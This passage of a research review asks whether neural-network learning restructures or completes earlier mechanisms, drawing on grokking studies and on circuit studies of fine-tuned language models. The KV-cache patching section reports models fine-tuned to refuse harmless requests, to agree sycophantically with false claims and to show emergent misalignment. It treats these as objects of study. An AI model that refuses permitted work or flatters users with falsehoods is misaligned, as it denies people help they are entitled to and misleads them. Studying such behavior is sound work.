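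| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During memorization, the network learns the training pairs without using the clock frequencies. During circuit formation, the clock circuit develops alongside the memorized solution, and the network's answers on the training pairs gradually come to depend on it. Accuracy doesn't show this change, because the network already answers the training pairs correctly and still gets most other pairs wrong. During cleanup, weight decay, a penalty that pushes all weights toward zero, removes what is left of the memorized solution.

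Losing the memory can improve the answers because the memorizing part gives arbitrary scores to pairs it has never seen. Suppose the clock circuit puts the right answer ahead by 3 points, but the memory puts a wrong answer ahead of it by 5, so the network gets the pair wrong. If the memory's contribution shrinks to 2 points, the network gets the pair right, even if the clock circuit hasn't changed. In the real network, the restricted loss also kept falling during cleanup, so some of the jump probably came from further growth of the clock circuit.

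Both measures depend on knowing the finished circuit. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers typically derive such measures from the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers could not have used them to predict this jump, and would count a circle that the network formed and later dropped as part of the memory. This is a real possibility, since the final embedding contained a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly used.

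### Completion, restructuring or replacement

The excluded loss, which is measured with the clock circuit deleted, suggests that the circuit did not complete the earlier memorizing system. This loss was low at the end of memorization, rose as the clock circuit formed, and did not come back down. If the circuit had completed the earlier system, deleting it from the finished network would have restored the memorized answers.

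The embedding suggests that the memory did more than weaken. A higher loss alone would not show this, because the memory could have only become weaker, like the motion pathway in the dot-sorting network, and amplifying it would then restore it. By the end of training, the embedding had substantial strength at only six frequencies, which take up 12 directions. The other frequencies had faded, mostly during cleanup. Differences among 113 numbers span 112 independent directions. If the early code spread its variance evenly over all 112, a linear formula could recover only 12/112 of that variance, or about 11 percent, from the circles.

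The change therefore looks like restructuring by replacement. The embedding and neurons that had supported memorization came to support the clock circuit, much as the imagined recoded network replaced its arbitrary labels with an ordered line. In the real network, however, the new code developed alongside the old one over about 8,000 epochs.

During the jump itself, however, the network mainly lost an old part. The clock circuit was already largely in place by epoch 9,400, so neither a reorganization of the numbers nor the arrival of a last part describes the next few thousand epochs well.

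### Circuit efficiency

The three phases leave open why the network gives up a memory that already answers every training pair correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the memory costs too much. Their networks minimized:

L = prediction error + (α/2)P²

Here P is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and α is the strength of weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces large output scores with a small norm. Suppose the memory produces certain scores with a norm of 30 and the clock circuit produces the same scores with a norm of 20. Before multiplying by α, the penalty is 450 for the memory and 200 for the clock circuit. Training can lower the loss by moving weight from the memory to the clock circuit, even though the answers on the training pairs stay the same.

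The theory requires the efficient circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues reproduced the delay in a simulation with two ready-made circuits of adjustable strength. The delay disappeared when both circuits were learned equally fast, and the network never generalized when the general circuit was less efficient.

The theory also predicts that below some critical training set size, a memory needs less weight than a clock circuit, because a memory needs more weight for each additional example while a clock circuit works for every pair without changing. To test the theory, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data to produce almost pure clock circuits. The norm needed for a given score grew with the size of the training set in the first group and stayed the same in the second.

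Two stranger predictions also held up:

- **Ungrokking:** when networks that had learned modular addition perfectly continued training on a small enough subset of the pairs, their accuracy on the other pairs fell to near zero. The strength of weight decay did not affect where accuracy ended up.
- **Semi-grokking:** near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs showed a delayed rise to only partial accuracy. One ended at 83 percent.

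Ungrokking does not show that the old memory had survived, because the network had thousands of epochs to memorize again. Semi-grokking is more interesting for classifying the change. If those networks contain both a memory that still works and a clock circuit, deleting the clock circuit might restore the earlier system. In that case, the same task could lead to completion with about 2,000 training pairs and to restructuring with nearly 4,000.

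The theory's main weakness is its reliance on weight decay. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues used needed some form of regularization to grok, but other networks have grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that gradient descent itself may also favor efficient circuits.

### The move from lazy to rich learning

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) starts from a counterexample to the claim that a shrinking parameter norm explains late generalization. They trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network still generalized late, even though its parameter norm rose throughout.

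They proposed that the network first fits the training pairs through lazy learning, with nearly fixed features, and later moves to rich learning. The delay should be long if the starting features are poorly suited to the task and the network is slow to change them. The training set must also be large enough for good features to generalize, but small enough that the network can fit it without good features.

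Kumar and colleagues controlled how fast the features change by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, the network can fit the training pairs with tiny changes in its weights, so the features barely change, whereas a small constant means they have to change early. In a copy of the transformer from the 2023 study of the clock circuit, setting the constant to 0.15 nearly eliminated the delay, and larger values lengthened it.

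This is good evidence that the speed of feature learning affects the delay. It also explains why networks with large initial weights often grok, since large weights make learning lazier. On this account, though, the earlier system is little more than a readout on random features. A frozen-feature test before the jump should fail because the network has no useful code for numbers yet, but it would also have little organization to lose.

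### What later work did to both accounts

Chou and colleagues found that separability improved gradually before the jump. This conflicts with a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features hardly change until generalization begins.

They found a mismatch in the readout instead. Before the jump, the features matched the labels much better for training examples than for test ones, so each update to the readout mainly improved its fit to the training set. The gap peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100 percent and closed as the network generalized. Chou and colleagues therefore describe grokking as slow feature learning behind a fast readout.

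They also cast doubt on an example that Kumar and colleagues had used to extend their account beyond arithmetic, in which networks recognized handwritten digits after a long delay. Those networks started with unusually large weights and trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images, and the delay disappeared with ordinary training. In the delayed case, the representations got worse before they got better, and accuracy ended around 80 percent, compared with nearly 98 percent for a simple older method.

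In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave networks four different codes for the numbers and measured how much the kernel changed during training. It changed by similar amounts with all four, although only two produced grokking. Tuning the scale of the initial weights did not remove the delay either, so a lazy start is probably not its only cause.

A weaker version of the two-stage idea has survived. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow phase in which the network drifts toward the rich one. In this framework, weight decay can trigger or speed up the second phase, so the two accounts are partly compatible.

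*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still called the causal connection between the parameter norm and grokking unclear. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tested the connection by holding the norm at chosen values. The delay before grokking grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by a critical value, so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubles the delay.

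Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, asked whether the network also needs particular features. Howe trained a small transformer on addition modulo 97, with an extra loss term that favored similar representations for pairs of numbers in the same group. The pairs in a group had either the same sum, the same difference or nothing in common.

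| Added pressure | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| Group pairs with the same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Group pairs with the same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Group pairs at random | 0 of 20 |
| No groups, but the parameter norm copied from the same-sum runs | 0 of 15 |

Subtraction needs the same circles as addition and differs only in how it combines them, whereas a network can fit random groups only by memorizing them. The contrast between these two rows is strong evidence that a network can still generalize under pressure toward circles but not under pressure toward memorization. The last row shows that the norm alone does not explain the successful runs.

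Howe concludes that the delay is the time the network needs to form the right structure, but the results on speed don't fully support this. The fastest same-sum run generalized after 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for the same starting values without the extra term. However, rewarding the correct groups also made some runs fail, and it shortened the typical delay only at the strongest setting, by about 20 percent. Holding the norm down made the network generalize 8.6 times faster, even though this gives it no information about the task. The norm therefore seems to affect the timing at least as much as the features do.

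### Dimension falls long before the jump

If grokking is a reorganization of features, a measure of feature geometry might change at the same time as accuracy. *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) tracked the effective dimension of the hidden layers in a network that added numbers modulo 97. In ordinary runs, the dimension of the deepest layer fell below half its initial value after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the network generalized only after about 250,000 to 500,000 steps.

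In the four ordinary runs that generalized, the collapse came after 19,100 steps on average and generalization after 283,400, so about 93 percent of the wait came after the collapse. If the collapse is the reorganization, the jump to generalization must have depended on some other, slower change, such as strengthening the right circles or removing the memory. The effective dimension cannot identify which.

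The collapse might also have little to do with the clock circuit. A network can compress a memorized solution as well as a general one, and the collapse may come first only because it happens so early, like the fall in dimension that Billa measured. Kazanskii describes a sharp fall in dimension close to the jump, which is hard to reconcile with the reported collapse times. The network may compress in stages, with the 50 percent threshold marking only the first.

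To test whether compression matters, Kazanskii added a penalty on the variance outside the *d* strongest directions:

penalty = μ₍d+1₎ + μ₍d+2₎ + …

Each μ is the variance along one principal component, in order from largest to smallest. The penalty began after 2,000 steps, once the network had had time to fit the training pairs. The dimension collapsed after about 4,000 steps, and the network generalized about 3,000 steps later. On average, it generalized after 6,900 steps instead of 362,100, or 52 times faster. The slower average counts one run that never generalized as 500,000 steps.

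The comparison overstates the penalty's effect because the ordinary runs used weak weight decay. Raising weight decay tenfold without the penalty cut the average to 27,200 steps, and forced compression is about four times faster than that. In transformers of the standard width, forced compression was only about twice as fast, and with the same settings it made most runs of wider transformers fail.

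The experiment shows that a penalty on the geometry can change the point in training at which a network generalizes. It does not show that low dimension is the missing part, since ordinary networks reached low dimension and still did not generalize for hundreds of thousands of steps. Kazanskii suggests that the penalty raises the loss for solutions that spread over many directions. This resembles the circuit-efficiency account, except that the penalty applies to activity instead of weights.

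### Supplying the embedding

A more direct test is to supply the circles. In the experiment with four codes for the numbers, Xu and colleagues gave one network a code made of cosines and sines, and it learned the unseen pairs at the same time as the training pairs. The networks that used a one-hot code or embeddings from a commercial language model showed the usual long delay. Those embeddings carry general information about numbers, but apparently not in a form that suited this task.

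The researchers also obtained a useful code without writing it by hand. They trained a small, weak network on the same pairs and used its embedding to initialize that of a larger network, which then generalized with almost no delay. This worked even when the small network was a simple feed-forward network with 30 percent accuracy on unseen pairs and the larger one was an eight-layer transformer. Training both networks took about a fifth of the time needed to train the transformer from scratch.

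Xu and colleagues took the embedding from different points in the weak network's training. The larger network reached near-perfect accuracy with little delay only when the weak network had already started to generalize. Every embedding came from the same small network and had the same size, so the benefit must have come from what the embedding had learned.

These results suggest that the embedding is the slow part, and that the rest of the circuit forms quickly once the embedding is available. However, as in the clamping experiments, the network received this part at the start of training. It never had to build a memory on arbitrary labels, so the experiment can't show what would happen to such a memory. The network still had to learn how to combine the numbers, so the embedding was not the only missing part.

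A stricter test would put the finished embedding into a network that had just memorized its training pairs, without further training. If only the embedding were missing, the network should generalize at once. If memorization depends on the old embedding and no later part of the network can combine angles yet, accuracy should fall on the training pairs and stay low on the held-out pairs. The late growth of the clock circuit makes the second outcome more likely.

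The criteria give different verdicts because some compare the memorizing network with the finished one, while others concern only the jump:

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy curve | A sudden rise after 8,000 epochs of gradual circuit formation | Cannot decide |
| Feature geometry | The embedding ends up with substantial strength at only six frequencies | Restructuring |
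| Effective dimension | It halves long before the network generalizes | Cannot decide, and the halving is not the jump |
| Fate of components | Most neurons come to serve one frequency, and the memory fades | Restructuring by replacement |
| Deleting the clock circuit | The early performance on training pairs does not return | Restructuring, unless the memory is only weaker |
| Supplying the embedding | The delay nearly vanishes, but the network still needs training | The embedding is a bottleneck, which fits both explanations |
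| Checkpoints just before and after the jump | The memory disappears while the clock circuit grows stronger | Mainly the removal of an old part |

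## Fine-tuned language models as a test case

A network that learns modular addition starts from random weights, so before the jump it has little ability to lose beyond recalling its memorized pairs. A language model already has many abilities before fine-tuning, which can greatly improve some of them. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms or makes use of existing ones. Most of their studies compare a model only before and after training, so they can show how it changed but not whether its ability improved suddenly.

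The deletion test needs some care here. A fine-tuned model differs from its base model (the model before fine-tuning) only in its weights, so subtracting the difference always restores the base model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method of fine-tuning, makes this especially easy. It leaves each old weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

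Removing the low-rank update BA restores the base model exactly, whatever training did to its features. So the test is informative only if a researcher removes parts of the fine-tuned network, such as heads or features, and leaves the rest of the new weights in place.

### Patching between models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of facts about the things a text mentions. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 percent of the time.

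The circuit found in Llama-7B has 72 attention heads in four groups. Structure readers collect information about each segment of the text. Position detectors find the right object's position in the list, position transmitters carry that position to the last token, and value fetchers use it to look up the object.

They then tested whether three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B used the same circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average.

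| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, only the 72 old heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

This comes close to a deletion test. With all other heads neutralized, the old heads did better in the two arithmetic models than in the base model, so training had not broken up the old circuit. Random sets with the same number of heads scored at most 1 percent.

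However, the arithmetic models lost 9 or 10 of the 16 points they had gained, which means that much of the gain depended on other heads. When the researchers searched these two models for circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the old ones. The additional heads had the same functions as the old ones. The circuit had therefore gained heads while the old ones kept their functions, which fits completion.

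To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which works in four steps:

1. Run Goat-7B on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on the same prompt.
3. At the same heads, replace Llama-7B's outputs with the saved ones.
4. Let Llama-7B finish with its own weights, and check whether it names the right object more often.

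They did the same with FLoat-7B. Copying the value fetchers' outputs into Llama-7B raised its performance to the level of the fine-tuned models, and copying the position transmitters' outputs also improved it substantially.

Patching in the value fetchers' output provides weaker evidence than patching in the position transmitters' output. The value fetchers' output contains the object that the model should name, so the patch partly gives Llama-7B the answer. It also carries over any improvement from earlier steps. The position transmitters' output mainly contains the object's position, so Llama-7B's own value fetchers still had to look up the object. They did this more accurately than usual, which shows that they could already use a better signal.

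### Evidence that reasoning training reuses old parts

The dispute is sharper over reasoning training, which teaches models to write out long chains of steps before they answer. Developers train a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, which is called distillation, or use reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers.

Venhoff and colleagues argue in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) that base models already have many of the behaviors needed for reasoning, and that training mainly teaches them when to use them. Ward and colleagues argue in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) that training finds new uses for representations the base model already has. Whether this repurposing counts as completion depends on whether the representations still serve their old use, so researchers would have to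 test that too.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and also describes behavioral evidence for reuse. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually beat their base models when each gets only a few attempts at a problem, but base models sometimes catch up when both get many. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training may therefore mostly increase the probability of good solutions that the base model could already produce. This evidence does not show that both models use the same parts to produce them.

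Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, looked for such parts inside the models. They recorded a model's activity as it worked on four kinds of problem, including route planning and competition mathematics, and sorted the activity at each token into 50 clusters. Another language model then labeled the operation each cluster seemed to represent, such as finding the nearest neighbor on a route. For each cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads to get a vector *v*, which they added to the activity *h* with a strength of α:

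new activity = h + αv

Adding a vector made the model perform the corresponding operation more often, and vectors from one task could affect behavior on another. Adding and subtracting vectors also combined their effects.

Lippl and colleagues compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a fine-tuned version that is better at route planning even though its training did not target that task. They found that the fine-tuned model combined the operations better, which suggests that fine-tuning improved the coordination of existing parts. But the clusters came from the base model's activity, so they could not reveal a new code inside Phi-4-Reasoning.

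### Attention heads that appear after training

*Thinking Sparks!* provides the main evidence that fine-tuning can add new parts. It compares Qwen2.5-Math models with versions trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, through distillation. About two thirds of the attention heads in the base model's circuits stayed active after distillation, and many new heads joined them. The paper concludes that the new heads extend the old circuits rather than replace them.

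The pattern depended on the type of training. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from written solutions, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. During reinforcement learning, heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and only a few new ones remained at the end.

To test whether the new heads mattered, the researchers set the outputs of 5 to 10 heads to zero in the distilled models. The table gives percentage scores on three mathematics competitions and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

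| Distilled model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 18.6 |
| 1.5 billion, new heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 |
| 1.5 billion, heads found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 12.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
| 7 billion, new heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 | 35.8 |
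| 7 billion, heads found only in the base model's circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 | 37.3 |

In the smaller model, removing new heads lowered every score, although the drop on AIME 2024 was one problem out of 30. In the larger model, removing them raised three of the four scores. These results are weak evidence that the new heads produce the reasoning.

Removing the heads found only in the base model's circuit lowered the smaller model's AMC score by 13 points, almost twice as much as removing the new heads did. If those heads had dropped out during distillation, removing them should have had little effect. Either the distilled model still used them and the circuit analysis missed them, or setting them to zero caused unrelated damage.

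Some of the new heads also seem to have affected the model's output before training, since its scores on two sets of competition problems changed when the researchers halved these heads' outputs in the base model. The heads they tested had joined the circuit early in reinforcement learning. The base model's score fell from 13.3 to 3.3 percent on AIME 2024 and rose from 56 to 63 percent on MATH.

The choice of prompts may explain why these heads looked new. The researchers built each model's circuit using text in that model's own style. A base model's answer might start with "To determine the molecular", and a reasoning model's with "Okay, so I have this problem". A head could therefore seem new only because it handles text in the reasoning model's style. Running both models on the same text would show whether the heads had changed.

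### Changes in the course of reasoning

Harrasse and colleagues studied the path that a model's activity takes from sentence to sentence. They compared four pairs of base and reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of problems. For each sentence a model wrote, they recorded the activity at its last token and compressed it into a short list of numbers, *z*. They then assumed that the model is always in one of several hidden states, each with its own rule for the next step:

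next z = Aₛz + bₛ + noise

The matrix Aₛ and the vector bₛ belong to state *s*. A table gives the probability that each state follows each of the others.

They conclude that reasoning training "globally reorganizes latent dynamics". Their most consistent evidence is that the transitions became less uniform in all four pairs, as measured by the distance between the transition probabilities and equal probabilities for every state.

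This distance adds little to two simpler numbers, the number of states and the probability of staying in the same one. If a model stays in its state with probability *p* and otherwise moves to each of the other K − 1 states equally often, the distance is exactly *p* − 1/K. This formula reproduces all eight reported averages to within about 0.02:

| Pair, before → after training | States in use | Probability of staying | Reported distance | p − 1/K |
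|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The distance grew in the two smaller Qwen pairs because the reasoning models used more states, and in the Llama pair because the reasoning model stayed in each state longer. The averages show little sign that the states followed a more definite order.

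Higher accuracy alone does not explain the change. On problems that both 14-billion-parameter models solved, with the number of states fixed at five, the reasoning model stayed in a state for an average of 8.65 sentences, compared with 2.86 for the base model. But each model was writing its own solution, so the states may partly reflect a difference in writing style.

To test whether the states were meaningful, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but shuffled which state each rule belonged to. This worsened next-step predictions for every model and problem set, especially in later layers. They describe the swap as a causal intervention, but it changed only their statistical model, not the network's activity. The result shows that different states follow different rules, but not that the network needs those states to reason.

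### What a successful transplant implies

A second intervention did change the network's activity. Harrasse and colleagues tried to give base models the dynamics of their reasoning versions without changing the base models' weights. Every 20 tokens, they found the reasoning model's state closest to the base model's current activity and looked up the most likely next state. They then pushed the activity in the direction that the fitted rule for that state predicted.

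They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight new attempts succeeded. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 60 percent of these problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 22 and 24 percent of those from two other sets. Llama solved 28 to 46 percent, depending on the set.

The baseline for these scores is zero only because the researchers selected problems that the base model had failed. Some of those failures were probably bad luck. A model that solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts has a 43 percent chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight new attempts. The paper doesn't report new attempts without the push or with pushes in random directions, so it can't show how much the transplant helped. The reasoning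 models also usually stay in the same state, so many of the pushes may only have made the base model continue what it was doing.

If better controls confirmed the effect, it would support the claim that these dynamics influence the answers, but it would count against the stronger claim that training reorganized the model's parts. After each push, the base model computes the remaining steps with its own weights. If reasoning depended on a new code that those weights could not use, the push should fail, just as a transplant into the recoded network's old checkpoint would fail. Success would suggest that the base model already had most of the necessary parts and lacked something to select or sustain them.

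This argument is stronger when the transplant contains little of the solution. The value fetchers that Prakash and colleagues copied contained the answer, whereas the only information these pushes contain about the problem comes from the base model's activity.

Harrasse and colleagues come close to this interpretation in another experiment, where they used the dynamics fitted to one model to predict its partner's activity. Using the base model's dynamics for the reasoning model reduced the predictive fit by 25 percent on average, and the reverse reduced it by 17 percent. They conclude that training reorganizes a "dynamical scaffold already present in the base model".

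### Exchanging the memory of a prompt

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, transferred stored representations between base and fine-tuned models in both directions. In each attention layer, a transformer's KV cache stores two vectors for every token processed: a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which contains the information passed to them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can affect later ones only through this cache, so transferring it between models separates how a model processes a prompt from how it generates an answer.

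They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on 12 behaviors:

- **Conventions:** answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step even when told to give only the answer.
- **Dispositions:** agreeing with false claims about geography (a form of sycophancy), and three cases of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice makes a model harmful more generally.
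- **Capabilities:** extracting records in a data format called JSON, translating requests into a formal structure (semantic parsing), and converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling into pronunciation.

Having the base model answer from the fine-tuned model's cache tests whether the new way of reading the prompt is enough to produce the behavior. The reverse swap, in which the fine-tuned model answers from the base model's cache, tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on that new reading.

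| The fine-tuned model's cache is | Relied upon | Not relied upon |
|---|---|---|
| **Sufficient** | German, refusal, lowercase, misalignment, sycophancy, and step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| **Not sufficient** | Misalignment in the Qwen models, if the exchange leaves out the last token of the prompt | JSON, semantic parsing, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

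Conventions and dispositions mostly transferred with the cache, but capabilities mostly did not. Some transfers were partial. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers in 7.2 percent of cases. The base model never gave harmful answers on its own, but it gave them in 4.8 percent of cases when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer. Much of the effect came from a few tokens, such as those in the standard instructions and the chat format markers, which were the same in every training example.

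These results favor completion for the conventions and dispositions. The base model could use the new representations with its own weights, and restoring the old ones in the fine-tuned model removed most of the behavior. The base model could also follow all the conventions when prompted to, so training only had to supply the signal.

The fine-tuned models kept most of their new capabilities when they used the base model's cache for the prompt. As in a successful frozen-feature test, the old representations of the prompt were good enough for a new later stage. This suggests completion rather than restructuring, although the failure of capabilities to transfer in the opposite exchange might seem to favor restructuring. But the later stage includes every layer of the network as it writes the answer, so it is much more powerful than a simple readout and may have restructured something itself.

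Loos and Eberle cite experiments in which researchers trained a cache specifically for reasoning tasks and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning. A cache can therefore carry a capability when it is trained for that purpose, and Loos and Eberle's own result describes only what ordinary fine-tuning stores there.

A behavior's position in the table also depends on how the model was trained. The main experiments used LoRA at one learning rate, which controls the size of each update. At that rate, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering in German when it used the base model's cache. At ten times the rate, it still answered in German 64 percent of the time, and at twenty times the rate, 86 percent. Over the same range, the fine-tuned model's cache made the base model answer in German at least 78 percent of the time. Stronger training had therefore added a second way to produce the behavior. Updating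 all the weights instead of using LoRA had a similar effect at lower learning rates.

These experiments covered only narrow tasks and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They also did not test reasoning ability, because the researchers scored step-by-step reasoning by whether the model wrote out several numbers, regardless of whether its answer was right.

### How much of the dispute is real

Some results seem to conflict because the researchers intervened at different places. Prakash and colleagues transferred entity tracking between models, and the heads that helped most work at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Loos and Eberle mostly could not transfer an ability by exchanging caches, which leaves that step to the receiving model. Both results suggest that these abilities improved mainly at the stage that produces the answer.

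The choice of what to compare explains more of the disagreement. Suppose a base model can plan, calculate and check its work, but checks only 5 percent of its calculations. Training adds a part that makes it check half of them. A researcher who compares the heads or features behind these three operations will find no change, while one who compares the sequence of states will find a large change. This change is completion, because removing the new part would restore the old behavior. Lippl et al. and Harrasse et al. could both be describing a change of this kind.

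Studies that compare attention heads have more similar findings than their conclusions suggest. Prakash and colleagues found that a circuit had grown from 72 to 175 heads, and described this as enhancing an existing mechanism. *Thinking Sparks!* also found that most old heads remained and many new ones joined them, but emphasized the new ones.

The two studies disagree about what the additional heads do. Prakash and colleagues found that these heads did the same jobs as the old ones, while *Thinking Sparks!* describes heads that have new functions and were negligible in the base model. Both could be right, since Prakash and colleagues used lists of boxes and *Thinking Sparks!* used competition mathematics. But halving some of the supposedly new heads had a large effect on the base model, which counts against the claim that they were negligible before training.

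Harrasse and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of where the dynamics came from. They followed Llama through a training run and found that it used more states after the first quarter, from 2 to 9 on one set of problems. They conclude from this run that the structure was not inherited from pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the base model already had a scaffold. The probability of staying in a state also fell during this run, although it had risen in their main comparison for Llama.

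A full deletion test on a reasoning model could settle part of the dispute, and *Thinking Sparks!* describes a useful candidate. After training on written solutions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed more problems it had previously solved than it solved for the first time, often because it overcomplicated short calculations. The test would show whether removing the new heads lets the model solve the old problems again.

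## Whether the Gestalt distinction survives in mechanistic terms

In both test cases, the verdict depended on which checkpoints, parts and features a researcher compared. A skeptic could conclude that restructuring and completion are just two ways to describe the same change in weights. Four arguments support that conclusion.

### The argument from small steps

Training changes a network only through small weight updates, each in a direction that reduces the current error. If restructuring means that a whole changes its organization at once, then networks never restructure, because no single update is large enough to count.

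The best reply is that restructuring concerns the organization that results, whatever the size of the steps. Suppose the imagined recoded network replaced its arbitrary labels over 1,000 steps, and the code for each number at step *t* was a mixture:

code = (1 − t/1000) × old label + (t/1000) × position on the line

Each step changes the mixture by a thousandth. At step 500, the label is still present at half strength, and a readout might recover it. By step 1,000, the label is gone, and the memory that relied on it no longer works. The network has restructured its code gradually, with no single step that accounts for the change.

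The argument would also rule out completion, since a new connection grows through the same small updates. The updates are also not entirely local. If a network's output is w₂w₁x, the update to w₁ is proportional to w₂, so it depends on the rest of the network. In the gate model, for example, the color weight could hardly change while its gate was closed.

The argument does count against the Gestalt claim that restructuring is sudden. In *Graph-Theoretic Confirmation of Restructuring During Insight* (1994), Durso, Rea and Dayton attribute to the Gestalt psychologists the view that restructuring is rapid because the solver has to overcome a fixation. Gradient descent has no separate process that could produce such a sudden change. But Bilalić and colleagues argue that restructuring may not always be sudden in people either, so a theory can keep the idea of restructuring without requiring it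 to be sudden.

### One link that reorganizes a whole

A more serious argument accepts that wholes can be reorganized, but holds that completion can do it:

1. Adding one link to a system is completion, because deleting the link brings back the earlier system.
2. One link can change how many of the other parts are related.
3. A change in how the parts of a whole are related is what the Gestalt psychologists meant by restructuring.

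If all three premises are true, the same event can be both completion and restructuring, and the distinction collapses.

Melissa Schilling's small-world model of insight (2005) shows how one link could have this effect. The model represents a person's knowledge as a network of associated concepts. In a small-world network, most links join close neighbors, but a few shortcuts keep the average path between any two concepts short. Schilling proposed that insight occurs when a person forms an unusual link between remote concepts. Scientific American's *The Controlled Chaos of Creativity* describes the result as a shorter average path, a new perspective on the whole network and a cascade of further connections. Bieth and colleagues point out that the new link need not join concepts directly relevant to the problem.

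A small example shows the size of the effect. Twenty concepts form a ring, each linked only to its two neighbors, and then one link is added between two concepts on opposite sides.

| Measure | Ring | Ring with one shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 20 | 21 |
| Average steps between two concepts | 5.26 | 4.27 |
| Average steps from either end of the shortcut | 5.26 | 3.11 |
| Average steps from a concept halfway between the ends | 5.26 | 5.26 |

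The shortcut brings 61 of the 190 pairs of concepts closer together. All 20 concepts were equally central before, but now each of the two joined by the shortcut is closer, on average, to the rest than any other concept is. In a very large ring, one such shortcut still reduces the average path length by about a quarter.

Durso and colleagues looked for a similar change in people. They chose the riddle about the man in the bar because it leaves out one piece of information, that the man has hiccups. Six people who had solved it and six who had failed rated how closely 14 terms were related, and the researchers built a graph of the strongest relations for each group. The solvers' graph centered on "remedy" and "relieved", while the non-solvers' graph centered on concepts from the story, such as the man and the bartender. The correlation between distances in the two graphs was zero.

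That zero correlation is less striking because low correlations also occurred without any insight: the graph from people who had never heard the riddle correlated only 0.15 with the graph from people who failed to solve it. In the ring, distances before and after the shortcut correlate at 0.73, so the solvers probably differed from the others in more than one link.

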